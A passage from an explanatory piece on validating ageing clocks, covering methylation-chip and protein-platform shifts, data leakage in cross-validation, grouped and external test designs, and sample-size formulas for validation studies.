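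Each person's two profiles had a rank correlation of 0.97 to 0.98 across the 721,378 probes that the chips share. But when the team correlated each probe's readings across people, only about a quarter of probes had a correlation above 0.70. The rest averaged below 0.30.

These results are compatible because the two correlations measure different things. The first measures whether sites with high methylation on one chip also have high methylation on the other. Most sites are close to either fully methylated or fully unmethylated in everyone, so almost any working chip will give a high correlation. The second measures whether people with slightly higher methylation at one site keep their rank on the other chip. This correlation can be low because people usually differ very little at a single site.

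Suppose that average levels vary between sites with a standard deviation of 0.35, that people differ at each site with a standard deviation of 0.015, and that each reading has independent noise of 0.02. Then

r across sites = (0.35² + 0.015²) / (0.35² + 0.015² + 0.02²) = 0.997

r across people at one site = 0.015² / (0.015² + 0.02²) = 0.36

A clock works with differences between people, so the correlation across the whole chip is little evidence of whether the clock will still work. The correlation at a single site isn't a direct measure of harm either. If a probe reads 0.05 too high for everyone, its correlation stays perfect, but the estimated age can still shift by years. And a poor correlation does no harm at a probe the clock gives no weight.

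Much of the low agreement at single sites also has causes other than the change of version. Zhuang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which readings from the same type of chip had average correlations of only 0.38 (EPICv1) and 0.36 (450K). The size of the disagreement is a more useful comparison. When the team measured a sample twice on the same version, the readings differed by an RMSE of 0.021 to 0.026, compared with 0.037 to 0.042 across versions. If noise is similar on both versions, subtracting the squared RMSEs and taking the square root gives a typical shift of about 0.03 per site due to the version. That is about as large as the typical difference between younger and older people at Horvath's sites, although the shifts partly cancel in a weighted sum.

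In the three cohorts that the team processed in Vancouver, estimates from Hannum's clock, the Skin and Blood clock and PhenoAge differed significantly between versions. In the German cohort, estimates from every clock except Horvath's differed significantly. The effect sizes ranged from 0.27 to 4.14, measured not in years but as Cohen's d, which is an average difference divided by a standard deviation. DunedinPACE also differed significantly in three of the four cohorts.

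Two checks showed that missing sites were only part of the cause and that readings at the shared sites had also shifted. When Zhuang and colleagues restricted both datasets to the shared probes, so that every clock lacked the same sites on both versions, the estimates still differed. They also applied the new clock that Garma and Quintela-Fandino had trained on shared sites, and its estimates differed significantly between versions too. Known faults, such as probes that bind to several places in the genome or whose chemical design changed, explained only about a tenth of the sites that varied between people but agreed poorly between versions.

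### Thirty children on three chips

Lussier and colleagues measured blood from 30 South African five-year-olds on the 450K and both EPIC chips. Averaged over seven clocks, the correlation between the children's estimates was 0.84 for the 450K and EPICv1, 0.75 for the 450K and EPICv2, and 0.71 for the two EPIC versions. The children were almost exactly the same age (the standard deviation was about 20 days), so age contributed almost nothing to these correlations. It is therefore fairer to compare them with the correlations between age gaps in the 67 adults, which ranged from 0.57 to 0.96, than with Zhuang and colleagues' correlations between versions, which reached 0.996 for some clocks.

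On EPICv2, Hannum's clock consistently gave the children negative ages. This is consistent with the missing terms dropping out of the sum, since subtracting 25 years from a five-year-old's estimated age gives about −20. DunedinPACE was among the most stable clocks even though more than a tenth of its sites are missing from EPICv2, so the number of missing sites is a poor guide to how much a clock's estimates will change. Versions of the clocks built from principal components had correlations above 0.97 between all three chips.

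In the children's data, the median reliability of a single site, on a scale where 1 means no measurement noise, was 0.39 on the 450K, 0.42 on EPICv1 and 0.38 on EPICv2. These estimates are rough because only two children's samples were repeated on every chip, but they suggest that missing sites and offsets cause more trouble than extra noise. Of the 828,436 sites present on at least two chips, 77.5 per cent had significantly different readings between chips. The median difference was only about 0.01, but the difference exceeded 0.05 at 67,133 sites.

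### Which remedies worked?

Zhuang and colleagues tried two methods of standard normalisation, which adjusts for differences in dye colour, background brightness and probe design, but neither removed the difference between EPIC versions. Three other approaches eliminated the significant differences: calculating age gaps separately for each version, including the version as a variable in the regression, and adjusting the methylation levels beforehand with ComBat, a program for correcting batch effects.

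The success of the first two is weak evidence that they work, because the test was almost certain to find no difference. Age gaps from a regression line with an intercept always average zero. If the analyst fits a separate line for each version, both averages are zero, and a test comparing them cannot find a difference. Adding the version to the regression has the same effect. ComBat aligns the mean and variance of each site between versions, which nearly guarantees that the test finds no difference when the same people are in both groups.

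These adjustments may still be useful because they remove an offset that would otherwise distort a comparison, but they can't restore a person's rank. For the clock with the lowest correlation between chip versions, many people with a high age gap on one chip would have an ordinary one on the other, even if the averages matched. Adjusting for cell mixture adds another difference, because the estimated shares of several immune cell types also changed by one or two percentage points between versions.

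### When a study changes chips halfway

All three adjustments require the platform version to be unrelated to what is being studied. Long-running studies often can't meet this condition. *Consortium Profile*, which describes a group of cohorts studying methylation and brain development, reports that the chip type sometimes varies within a single longitudinal cohort.

Suppose that a clock's age estimate rises by exactly one year per calendar year, and that a new chip adds 3.1 years to everyone's estimate. A study measures its participants on the old chip, then five years later on the new one. The participants appear to have aged 8.1 years, or 62 per cent faster than the calendar. If the new chip instead lowered estimates by 3.1 years, they would appear to have aged only 1.9 years, and if they had taken a drug between the two measurements, researchers might credit it with slowing their ageing.

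Recruiting more people narrows the confidence interval around the wrong value. Garma and Quintela-Fandino analysed blood drawn repeatedly from one man over three days, and the age estimates from Horvath's clock varied with a standard deviation of 2.0 years. If other people vary as much, the difference between two visits has a standard deviation of about 2.8 years from this source alone. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the apparent ageing would then be 7.5 to 8.7 years with 100 participants and 7.9 to 8.3 years with 1,000, and neither interval contains the true value of five years.

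Adding the chip version to the regression doesn't help. In the model

clock age = a + b × years since baseline + c × version

the version is 0 at baseline and 1 at follow-up, so the data determine only the sum 5b + c = 8.1. Normal ageing with an offset (b = 1, c = 3.1) fits exactly as well as fast ageing without one (b = 1.62, c = 0). ComBat would make the two visits agree by removing the real five years of ageing together with the offset. Calculating age gaps separately at each visit still allows the study to compare participants with one another, but not to find out whether the whole cohort has aged faster.

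A trial with a control group is in a better position. If both groups change chips at the same time and the offset is the same for everyone, it cancels when the analyst compares their changes. What remains is the scatter between people. When age gaps have a standard deviation of σ on both chips and a correlation of ρ between them, switching chips adds a standard deviation of

σ √[2(1 − ρ)]

to each person's change, even if nothing happens to the person. With σ at 5 years, this is 1.4 years for the highest correlation that Zhuang and colleagues found and 4.6 years for the lowest. If this were the only source of scatter, a trial using the less stable clock would need about ten times as many participants to detect the same effect.

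The study can separate ageing from the offset if it has kept some of the baseline DNA. Zhuang and colleagues suggest rerunning a few earlier samples when a study moves to EPICv2. If the difference between chips varies from person to person with a standard deviation of 3 years, running 36 old samples on the new chip estimates the average offset with a standard error of half a year. Delaying this is risky because Illumina no longer makes the 450K or EPICv1, so a study that uses up its old DNA can't make the comparison later. A customer who buys a test every year has even less protection if the company changes chips, because no one can detect an offset from one person's results.

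### Two ways to measure a protein

Differences between platforms are larger for protein clocks. The two main platforms, SomaScan and Olink, detect proteins in different ways, as *Correlation between Olink and SomaScan proteomics platforms* (Assi, Landzberg and colleagues, 2025) describes. SomaScan uses aptamers, short strands of modified DNA that fold into a shape that binds a particular protein. The laboratory captures the proteins with aptamers, washes away loosely bound material, and uses the brightness of a fluorescent label to measure how much of each aptamer remains. Olink uses two antibodies per protein, each carrying a strand of DNA. If both antibodies bind to the same protein molecule, their strands come close enough to pair up, and an enzyme extends them into a DNA sequence that the laboratory can copy and count.

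Both methods measure a protein indirectly, through reagents that bind to it, and give relative values rather than concentrations. A genetic variant that alters the protein's shape can affect this binding and so change the reading without changing the amount of protein. Similarly, a variant near a CpG site can distort a methylation clock's estimate.

Assi and colleagues measured 491 proteins on both Olink and SomaScan in 71 adults born with severe heart defects who had undergone surgery that reroutes blood past the heart to the lungs. The median correlation between the platforms was 0.46, and for 79 proteins it was negative. Both platforms agreed reasonably well with clinical tests for the four proteins the team could check, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.95 for Olink and 0.62 to 0.93 for SomaScan. The platforms can therefore measure some proteins well, but a clock may give weight to others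 on which they disagree.

Missing inputs are also more common with protein platforms than with methylation chips. In the data used in *Machine learning cross-platform proteomic imputation enables protein quality scoring* (Li, Alaa and colleagues, 2026), Olink and SomaScan shared only 1,737 proteins, or 60 per cent of the Olink proteins and 35 per cent of the SomaScan ones. If the 204 proteins in the Olink clock of Argentieri's group are typical, SomaScan would lack about 80 of them. The clock's accuracy in other countries was always measured on Olink data, so it doesn't imply that the clock would work on SomaScan data.

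### Clocks that lost their scale

A clock may not fit new data even when they come from the same manufacturer as its training data. Robinson, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Associations of proteomic age clocks with lifestyle risk factors, incident chronic diseases*, applied five published SomaScan clocks to 17,473 people in the European Prospective Investigation into Cancer and Nutrition. The clocks' estimates had correlations of 0.75 to 0.89 with calendar age, but two of the clocks, Tanaka and Lehallier, underestimated age.

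Robinson and colleagues attribute this to scaling. The Tanaka clock was trained on data from an early SomaScan version that measured about 1,300 proteins, whereas the version used for the European samples measured about 7,000. The manufacturer supplies a multiplication factor for each protein to convert between some versions, but the team could not convert its data to the scale this clock needs. The Lehallier clock was trained on protein levels scaled by each protein's average in the training population. A new user can't reproduce that step without knowing those averages in comparable units. Using the new cohort's averages instead would erase any real difference in average age between the cohort and the training population.

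The team corrected the estimates by fitting a smooth curve of clock age against calendar age and measuring each person's distance from the curve. The usual adjustment of the age gap fits a straight line instead. Fitting a curve removes any bend in the relation as well as the offset, but it doesn't give a usable age in years. The resulting age gaps were still associated with mortality.

The clocks still differ after the correction. The corrected gaps had a standard deviation of 5.7 years on the Tanaka clock and 2.3 years on the Sathyan clock, and the correlation between the two was only 0.35. The clocks use different proteins and were trained on different populations, so the scaling failure may not be the cause.

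### Translating one platform into the other

If a cohort has only Olink data and a clock needs SomaScan data, a second model could estimate the missing values. Li and colleagues built such models using data from 5,325 Americans whose blood was measured on both platforms. The average correlation between the platforms for the same protein was 0.36. For each protein on one platform, they trained a series of small decision trees to predict its value from all the proteins on the other. This can work even when the two platforms disagree about a protein, because other proteins may rise and fall with it.

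The team trained the models on 3,993 people and tested them on the remaining 1,332. The correlation between a protein's estimated and measured values on the same platform averaged 0.57, so the estimates captured roughly a third of the variation between people. For 22 per cent of the proteins, the correlation was below 0.4. Such estimates tend to vary less between people than real measurements do, so a clock that relies on them may give ages that are too close to the average.

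The team then applied the models to 41,405 people in the UK Biobank, who had only Olink data, and 3,171 older Americans, who had only SomaScan data. These cohorts had no measured values to compare with the estimates, so the team checked whether the estimates reproduced known associations. The protein SVEP1 is on SomaScan but not on Olink. In an earlier study, dementia risk rose by 42 or 49 per cent per standard deviation of SVEP1, depending on which of two aptamers measured it. With the estimated values in the UK Biobank, the increases were 47 and 33 per cent. In a second test, 17 of 18 estimated SomaScan measurements were significantly associated with heart failure. For proteins on both platforms, the estimated values gave results closer to those of the original SomaScan study than the actual Olink measurements did.

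Reproducing a protein's association with disease is weaker evidence that an estimate is accurate than reproducing the protein's measured level. The SVEP1 estimate drew much of its information from another protein, LTBP2, which alone accounted for about half of the variation in SVEP1. If LTBP2 is related to dementia, the estimate could predict dementia even if it reflected SVEP1 poorly. An age clock can be tested more directly, though Li and colleagues did not report such a test. Their 1,332 test participants have measurements from both platforms, so a researcher could calculate each person's clock age from the real SomaScan values and from the estimated ones, then compare the two.

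## What does a test on held-out samples from the same data miss?

Li and colleagues tested their protein models on people from the same group that supplied the training data. Such an internal held-out test estimates a model's error on more people from the same source, measured in the same way. It doesn't measure the model's error on a new population, tissue or platform, because the test samples don't include one. Even for the original source, the estimated error can be too low if information about the test samples is used in developing the model.

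### What cross-validation estimates

The simplest internal test is a random split. The analyst sets aside perhaps a fifth of the samples, trains on the rest and scores the finished model on the samples set aside. *Designing Epigenetic Clocks for Wildlife Research* recommends a separate test set where possible, but notes that small studies can rarely spare the samples. The alternative is k-fold cross-validation, which divides the N samples at random into k parts, or folds, and predicts each fold with a model trained on the others. The estimated error is

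(1/N) Σᵢ L(yᵢ, f₋ᵢ(xᵢ))

where L is the loss, such as the absolute error, and f₋ᵢ is the model trained without the fold that contains person i. Every prediction is for someone outside that model's training data, so fitting noise doesn't lower the error. The k models each learn from fewer people than the final model, which uses everyone, so the estimate tends to be slightly too high.

When k equals N, the method is called leave-one-out. Suppose a model tested this way ignores methylation and predicts the average age of its training data. Its prediction for person i is (Nȳ − yᵢ)/(N − 1), where ȳ is the average age of all N people. This falls linearly as yᵢ rises, so the correlation between predicted and actual age is exactly −1. *Cohort Effects, Not Treatment Response, Dominate Public Immunotherapy Cohorts* (2026) warns of the same effect in yes-or-no predictions, where models with no real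 signal tend to score worse than chance.

Cross-validation can also be used to choose a model's settings, such as the strength of the penalty, but the winning setting's cross-validated error then underestimates its true error. If an analyst tries 100 settings that all have a true MAE of 5.0 years, and each estimate has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.3 years, the lowest estimate will be about 4.25 years on average. In practice, the errors of similar settings are correlated, so the bias is usually smaller. Nested cross-validation avoids this bias with two loops. The inner loop picks the setting using only the training folds, and the outer loop then measures the error of the model with that setting on the held-out fold.

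If the data come from ten cohorts, random folds put people from all ten in both the training and test sets, whether or not the cross-validation is nested. The result therefore estimates performance on new people from those ten cohorts.

### Two laboratories

Suppose researchers pool two studies of equal size, one of children with a mean age of 10 and one of older people with a mean age of 70. Ages in each study are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5. A different laboratory processed each study, and measurements at one site unrelated to ageing are higher in one laboratory than in the other. A model that uses only this site predicts an age of 10 for everyone in the first study and 70 for everyone in the second.

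The variance of age in the pooled data is 30² + 5² = 925, of which the model explains 900. On a random split, its predictions therefore have a correlation of √(900/925) = 0.99 with age and an MAE of 5 × √(2/π) = 4.0 years. But they give no information about who is older within either study. The one-site clock uses a site that does change with age, and the table compares the model with that clock refitted to the same data.

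| Model | r, random split | MAE, random split | r within one study | MAE when trained on one study and tested on the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory only | 0.99 | 4.0 | None | 60 |
| One-site clock | 0.97 | 6.2 | 0.53 | 43 |

An analyst who chose between these models on a random split would pick the wrong one.

Testing on the other laboratory exposes the useless model, but the one-site clock also predicts age very poorly. When all the training ages are close to 10, least squares pulls every prediction towards 10, and a typical 70-year-old gets a clock age of 27. The two studies have almost no ages in common, so this test can't separate the effect of a new laboratory from that of a new age range. Researchers need several cohorts with overlapping ages to separate the two effects.

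### How test data leak into training

The laboratory-only model scores highly even though the data were split correctly. Leakage, in which information about the test samples reaches the model during development, can inflate the score further.

A held-out test can overstate accuracy if the same donor appears in both the training and test sets. *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis* describes an experiment by Yagis and colleagues on brain scans, each of which consists of many image slices. Accuracy was 94 per cent when they split the data by slice and 66 per cent when they split it by person. An ageing clock's accuracy could be inflated in the same way by repeated blood samples, or by blood and saliva, from the same person, because a model flexible enough to recognise a donor can return the age it learned for them. To prevent this, researchers can split the data by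 person rather than by sample and search pooled datasets for duplicates.

Normalising or batch-correcting the whole dataset before splitting it leaks information. In an early analysis for *Cohort Effects, Not Treatment Response, Dominate Public Immunotherapy Cohorts*, batch-correcting all the data before cross-validation gave a model an apparent AUC of 0.995, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some correction programs, including ComBat, can take each sample's outcome as an input to preserve differences related to it, which leaves traces of the test outcomes in the corrected test data. The analyst should estimate every average, scale and correction from the training samples alone and apply them unchanged to the test samples.

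Choosing sites before the split can make a clock built from pure noise look accurate. In a dataset of 100 people and 400,000 sites with random readings unrelated to age, about 15 sites will by chance have a correlation with age stronger than 0.4 in either direction. If the analyst keeps those 15 and only then divides the people into folds, an average of the sites, with signs reversed where necessary, will have a correlation with age of nearly 0.9 in both training and test folds. In new people the correlation would be zero. Repeating the selection from scratch within each training fold avoids this error.

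The last common route is repeated use of the test set. A team that checks the test error, changes the model and checks again is using the test set to choose among settings, as in the example with 100 settings, even if it never trains on a test sample. The team should finalise the model before scoring it once on the test set.

Randomly shuffling the outcomes and rerunning the entire procedure, including correction and selection, checks for most of these mistakes. Accuracy should fall to chance, and if it doesn't, the procedure is leaking information.

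### How common is leakage?

In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) collected reviews that had found leakage in 294 papers across 17 fields. They also reanalysed studies that used machine learning to predict civil wars. After they corrected the leakage, complex models did not perform substantially better than decades-old logistic regression. Their running list, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Princeton University), had reached 648 papers in 30 fields by May 2024.

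These totals depend on which fields somebody has reviewed, so they are not rates. Reviews of single fields disagree widely. *Information leakage and performance overestimation in EEG-based schizophrenia detection* covers 95 papers and identifies leakage in 61. The leakage comes from the split in 41 papers and from feature selection in 34, including 14 with both. *scicode-lint* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of MRI studies in which 45 per cent had procedures consistent with leakage. But *Are AI Neuroimaging Models Ready for Clinical Use?* rates 85 of 91 studies as low risk. That review relied on the studies' descriptions of their methods, which can easily omit a normalisation step run on the whole dataset.

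In the review of schizophrenia detection, the median best reported accuracy was 97 per cent in studies with leakage and 86 per cent in studies without it. Leakage may not account for all of that gap, because the two groups also used different data and models. The brain-slice experiment is cleaner evidence, since only the split changed. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) compares four classes of leakage across 2,047 datasets and ranks leakage through selection as the most serious.

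### Leaving out whole groups

A grouped split keeps all samples from the same source on the same side. Leave-one-cohort-out cross-validation trains on all cohorts but one in each round and tests on the one left out. The inner loop should also leave out whole cohorts, because random inner folds would favour settings that exploit differences between the training cohorts, just as a random split favours the laboratory-only model.

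*An epigenetic clock for Xenopus tropicalis* (Bennett, Morselli and colleagues, 2025) reports a model that predicts age from methylation, using 192 frogs from 34 tanks. All the frogs in a tank had the same age and strain, so a model could predict a frog's age from anything that set its tank apart. Leave-one-out testing gave a median error of 0.46 years and a correlation of 0.98. Leaving out a whole tank at a time raised the error to 0.84 years, while the correlation fell only to 0.94. When the team repeated this test with frogs assigned at random to imaginary tanks, the error was 0.47 years, so the increase came from the real tanks and not from the smaller training sets.

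Leaving out a tank can also remove most frogs of a particular age, so part of the increase may reflect a gap in the training ages. But the test also missed some sources of error. In 16 frogs that the team collected and processed separately, the median error was 1.01 years, even though some came from the same tanks as training frogs. The correlation in this group was 0.99, the highest of all.

Human clocks also lose accuracy when tested on new cohorts. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GT-Mamba*, pooled ten blood cohorts to build a neural network and reported an MAE of 2.85 years on samples held out at random. In five other cohorts, the MAE averaged 4.43 years but ranged from 2.8 to 7.8, so a user can't infer from the average how large the error will be in a particular cohort.

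*DeepStrataAge* (Lin, Giosan and colleagues, 2026) describes a clock from the testing company TruDiagnostic. In cohort-wise tests, the team left each of three outside cohorts out of training in turn and always kept the company's own samples in. The clock's MAE was 1.89 years in 999 further samples from the company, and 1.94 to 3.20 years across the cohort-wise tests and other test sets. The loss of accuracy looks small, but data from the left-out cohorts may have influenced the choice of the clock's 12,234 sites, because the team selected the sites from the pooled cohorts before leaving any out, according to the paper's outline of the method.

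The split also affects comparisons between clocks. DeepStrataAge ranked first of 26 clocks on the company's samples, where it had an advantage over clocks trained on data from elsewhere. *Bridging Sequence and Graph Structure for Epigenetic Age Prediction* (2026) tests on 20 per cent of the samples from each of 37 datasets, so every dataset in the test also supplied training samples. AltumAge, one of the clocks in that comparison, used its published weights and was not retrained on the 37 datasets.

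### A clock tested on younger people

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *A 209‐Site DNA Methylation Predictor of Chronological Age*, used Hannum's dataset of 656 people aged 19 to 101, developing their clock on 524 and holding out 132. They then fixed the model and tested it on the held-out people and on 355 healthy people aged 14 to 34 from another study. Both datasets came from the 450K chip.

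| Test data | People | MAE | RMSE | Average error | SD of errors | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held out from the same dataset | 132 | 4.2 | 5.4 | −0.1 | 5.4 | 0.93 |
| New cohort | 355 | 6.7 | 7.6 | −6.3 | 4.3 | 0.84 |
| New cohort, ages 19–34 | 220 | 5.7 | 6.6 | −5.2 | 4.1 | – |
| New cohort, ages 14–18 | 135 | 8.2 | 9.0 | −8.0 | 4.1 | 0.37 |

(Errors in years. The standard deviations follow from the published RMSE and average error.)

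The team also ran cross-validation within the 524 development samples, which gave an MAE of only 3.5 years. But it had already used all 524 people to choose the 209 sites, so the sites used to predict each fold had been chosen partly from that fold's own data. The gap between 3.5 and 4.2 years is roughly a little over twice its standard error, so chance could explain part of it. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their cross-validated comparisons are conditional on the chosen sites.

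The new cohort's age range accounts for nearly two fifths of the further loss in accuracy. The MAE rose by 2.4 years, but it would have risen by 1.5 without the teenagers, who were younger than anyone in the training data. The rest of the increase occurred at ages that the training data covered.

The fall in correlation, by contrast, can be explained by the age range alone. The published figures imply that ages had a standard deviation of about 15 years in the held-out samples and 5 in the new cohort. If the clock had followed age exactly as it did in the held-out samples, the narrower spread would have lowered the correlation from 0.93 to about 0.65, which is further than the actual fall to 0.84.

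The errors also varied less in the new cohort than in the held-out samples, so the whole increase in RMSE comes from the clock underestimating age. Regression to the mean can't be the cause, because it makes young people look older, as it did in the held-out samples. A curved relation between methylation and age is more plausible. Methylation changes faster early in life, so a straight line fitted to adults gives ages that are too low when extended to teenagers. Consistent with this, clock age rose by about 1.3 years per calendar year in the new cohort and by 0.8 in the held-out samples. But an offset from a different laboratory would also make everyone look too young, and the new cohort has nobody over 34, so its data can't show whether the offset persists at older ages.

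Some evidence from another cohort suggests that the ages in the training data affect a clock's error. In 46 people under 35, Wang and colleagues found an MAE of 8.5 years for Hannum's clock and 2.3 years for Horvath's. Hannum's clock came from the same dataset as the 209-site clock, while Horvath's training data included children. However, Hannum's clock also had about twice the error of Horvath's in another of their cohorts (15.8 years against 7.6), so its poor result in young people may not be due to their age.

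### Predicting recovery from schizophrenia

Age strongly affects methylation, so even a badly tested clock usually keeps some accuracy in new data. A model that relies on a weaker signal can lose all its accuracy. Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues (2024), in *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models*, tried to predict which patients with schizophrenia would be in remission after four weeks in a trial of antipsychotic drugs. They had outcomes for 1,513 patients from five trials and trained elastic nets on 217 predictors, including symptoms, psychiatric history and blood tests. Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of remitting and non-remitting patients that a model classifies correctly, so guessing scores 0.50.

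| Test | Average balanced accuracy | Results above chance |
|---|---|---|
| The patients used for training | 0.72 | 5 of 5 |
| Cross-validation within the trial | 0.60 | 3 of 5 |
| Each of the other trials | 0.54 | 3 of 20 |
| Trained on four trials, tested on the fifth | 0.54 | 2 of 5 |

The abstract and a statement from the University of Cologne both describe accuracy within a trial as high, but only the score on the training data, 0.72, fits that description. Cross-validation within the same trial gave 0.60, so two thirds of the fall from 0.72 to 0.54 was ordinary overfitting. The 0.60 may itself be slightly too high, because the team compared 400 penalty settings and took the accuracy of the best one from the same folds. The loss that clearly came with a change of trial was therefore at most 0.06.

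Chekroud and colleagues suggested that patients or procedures might differ too much between trials, or that the trials might not have collected the type or amount of data needed for good predictions. In *Predicting Remission in Schizophrenia Using Machine Learning*, Hieronymus, Hieronymus and colleagues (2025) proposed a simpler explanation, that the models had too many useless predictors for the number of patients. They mixed patients from 18 trials, so that training and test sets no longer came from different trials, and kept the original sample sizes. An elastic net with 33 predictors scored 0.58. When they added 184 columns of random numbers, it scored 0.54, the same as the original models had in unfamiliar trials.

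The team then combined five types of model and left out each of the 18 trials in turn. For 16 of them, accuracy was within the range expected if the trials didn't differ. This is weak evidence that the trials were alike, because most had only a few hundred patients, which made the expected range wide. The team had also picked the 33 predictors partly because they did well in earlier analyses, and had tuned the models on all 18 trials. A better test used 1,508 patients from three further trials that were not used for training or tuning. Balanced accuracy was 0.68, although these trials had no placebo group and fewer dropouts. Hieronymus and colleagues caution that the models may rely on something trivial, such as the fact that patients who start close to the threshold for remission are more likely to cross it.

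*Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications* also reports models that transfer between patient groups. The models predicted remission at three months in 594 people with established schizophrenia and 323 with a first episode of psychosis. Balanced accuracy was 62 to 69 per cent in cross-validation, and 64 to 66 per cent when the team trained models on one group and tested them on the other. Together, the later studies make it unlikely that differences between trials rule out prediction, but the accuracy they found is modest.

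### Choosing a model on external data

If an internal test can favour the wrong model, researchers have good reason to choose their model on external data. Argentieri and colleagues did so when they adopted gradient boosting, a decision-tree method that came second of six in Britain but first in China and Finland. This choice probably gave them a better ageing clock, but it meant that neither foreign cohort could serve as a fully independent test.

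With 3,977 people and a correlation of 0.92, the standard error is about (1 − 0.92²)/√3,977 = 0.002, so picking the best of six methods would typically raise the reported correlation by only 0.003 or less by chance. The uncertainty about other cohorts is larger. Gradient boosting may have suited something that the Chinese and Finnish data share, and because both foreign cohorts were used to choose it, there is no third to show how well its advantage carries over.

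Researchers with two external cohorts can avoid this problem by using one to choose the model and the other to test it. Gradient boosting performed best in both cohorts, so the Chinese cohort alone would have led to the same choice, and the Finnish correlation of 0.94 would have come from an independent test. The researchers would have to decide which cohort to use for choosing the model before seeing either result.

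## How should an external validation be designed?

A team that has set a cohort aside for the final test should write down which measures it will report and how large an error counts as failure before it compares any clock age with a calendar age. If it decides after seeing the results, it can nearly always find some measure or subgroup on which the clock did well.

### What is the clock for?

The plan starts with the intended use, because that determines which errors matter. A constant offset doesn't affect a comparison within one cohort, but a company that sells individual results can't tolerate one. That company's clock also has to work on samples that customers collect at home. The plan should name the people, the sample type, the instrument and the comparison or decision that the clock will inform.

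Validation studies often use whatever dataset is available. In 2022, Matthew Sperrin and colleagues proposed the term targeted validation for testing a model in the population and setting where people will use it. Under this approach, an age clock built on a large sample of its intended population may need only a careful internal test, without an external cohort. Good results in ten foreign cohorts also don't show how well a clock works in a clinic whose patients resemble none of them. This approach is hard to apply to age clocks because builders publish the weights and other people then use them on almost anything. If nobody has limited the intended population, the test cohorts have to cover a wide range of people and laboratories.

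### Fix the whole procedure

Along with the clock's weights, the team should keep fixed and test the steps that turn the instrument's raw output into the clock's inputs, the values substituted for missing sites, the rules for rejecting poor samples and the software version. If one of these steps needs data from a whole cohort, as the centring in Argentieri's protein clock does, the plan should rule out use on single samples.

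Ideally, someone without access to the calendar ages runs the clock and hands over the estimates before the team matches them to the ages. Any later change to the procedure creates a new clock, which needs new test data.

### Choose cohorts that differ in a known way

Each of the common designs changes some conditions and holds others constant.

| Design | Shift it isolates | What it leaves confounded |
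|---|---|---|
| Later patients at the same site | Change over time | New kinds of patient with new reagents or staff; the site's own habits stay the same and go untested |
| Another site in the same country | Change of site, with national conditions roughly constant | Local patients with local sample handling and laboratory |
| Another country | A large change of population, if the laboratory and assay stay the same | Ancestry with environment and sample collection; also the laboratory, if it changes |
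| The same sample remeasured on another platform | Measurement shift | Platform with day of processing and sample storage, unless the team also repeats the old platform |
| The same person in two tissues | Change of tissue | Miscalibration with a real difference in ageing; cell type with collection method |

Samples from a cohort in another country are usually measured in a different laboratory too, so an error there could come from the population or the platform. Even if the clock's age predictions are accurate, two opposite errors may be cancelling out. For example, the population may raise the predictions by three years while the platform lowers them by three, in which case the clock will become inaccurate when either one changes.

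Exchanging samples between laboratories separates measurement shift from other differences between countries. If laboratories in countries A and B each measure some blood from both countries, the difference between the laboratories on the same blood estimates the measurement shift. The difference between the two countries' blood in the same laboratory estimates everything else, including differences in how the clinics collected it. A few dozen exchanged samples can be more informative than thousands of extra people measured in only one place.

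### Decide how to measure failure

Archer, Snell and colleagues (2020), in *Minimum sample size for external validation of a clinical prediction model*, recommend three measures for models that predict a number. One is the calibration slope. Another is calibration-in-the-large, the average observed value minus the average prediction, which for a clock is the average error with its sign reversed. The third is the share of variance explained,

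R² = 1 − var(age − clock age) / var(age)

This R² is not always the square of the correlation. In the invented example with Ana, Ben, Carla, Dev and Eva, Clock B squeezed the ages together, so its R² is 0.75 despite a perfect correlation. Clock A was ten years too high for everyone, yet its R² is exactly 1, because the variance of the errors does not depend on their average. A team that reported only R² and the slope would conclude that Clock A was perfect, so the average error is needed to reveal the problem. The report should also include the MAE, because it is the easiest figure for a user to interpret.

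Each of these figures needs a confidence interval. For the average error, the 95 per cent interval extends about 1.96 × SD / √n on either side of the average, where SD is the standard deviation of the n errors. For the MAE, the analyst can draw thousands of random samples from the test cohort, with replacement, and take the range of the middle 95 per cent of the resulting MAEs.

The plan should state what results would be acceptable, such as an average error within two years of zero and a slope between 0.9 and 1.1. It should also name a baseline, such as predicting the cohort's average age for everyone. The RMSE of this baseline is the standard deviation of the ages, and its MAE is about 0.8 times that if the ages are normally distributed. The baseline is demanding because it uses the new cohort's average age, which the clock doesn't. The one-site clock did worse than this baseline in the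 older cohort.

Errors in different groups can also cancel out in a whole-cohort average, so the team should report results by sex, ancestry and age band. The results by age depend on whether the bands use clock age or calendar age. In its own training population, the one-site clock underestimates the age of 80-year-olds by 6.6 years on average, yet people with a clock age of 73 are 73 on average.Sorting people by clock age checks calibration, but a customer who knows their own age will look at the gap between the two ages, and sorting by calendar age shows how that gap varies.

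### How many people are enough?

In the MAGENTA study, the correlation between Horvath's clock and calendar age was 0.68 among 21 Cuban controls. Analysts usually calculate a confidence interval for a correlation by transforming it to z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)], which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3). Here z is 0.83 with a standard error of 0.24, which gives a 95% interval of 0.37 to 1.29, or 0.35 to 0.86 when transformed back to correlations. That range includes both the White controls' 0.72 and the Puerto Ricans' 0.45, so the Cuban result is compatible with the clock working either normally or badly.

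Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) illustrate the same problem with a simulation in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*. They assumed that a model's predictions of deterioration in hospital patients with covid-19 were exactly right, then generated 100 validation studies of 100 patients each. Among patients with a predicted risk of 90 per cent, the observed risk ranged from about 60 to 100 per cent across studies. A study of this size could therefore make a perfectly calibrated model look seriously wrong, and presumably could also make a poor one look fine.

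Archer and colleagues give a formula for the number of people needed to estimate each measure with a chosen standard error, SE:

R²: n = 4R²(1 − R²)² / SE²

average error: n = var(age) × (1 − R²) / SE²

calibration slope: n = λ²(1 − R²) / (SE² × R²) + 1

R² is the value the team expects in the new cohort, and λ is the expected slope, normally 1. A 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate. The average error uses the usual formula for a mean, since var(age) × (1 − R²) is the variance of the errors. The fourth requirement, estimating the standard deviation of the errors to within about 10 per cent, always takes 235 people. The study needs the largest of the four sample sizes.

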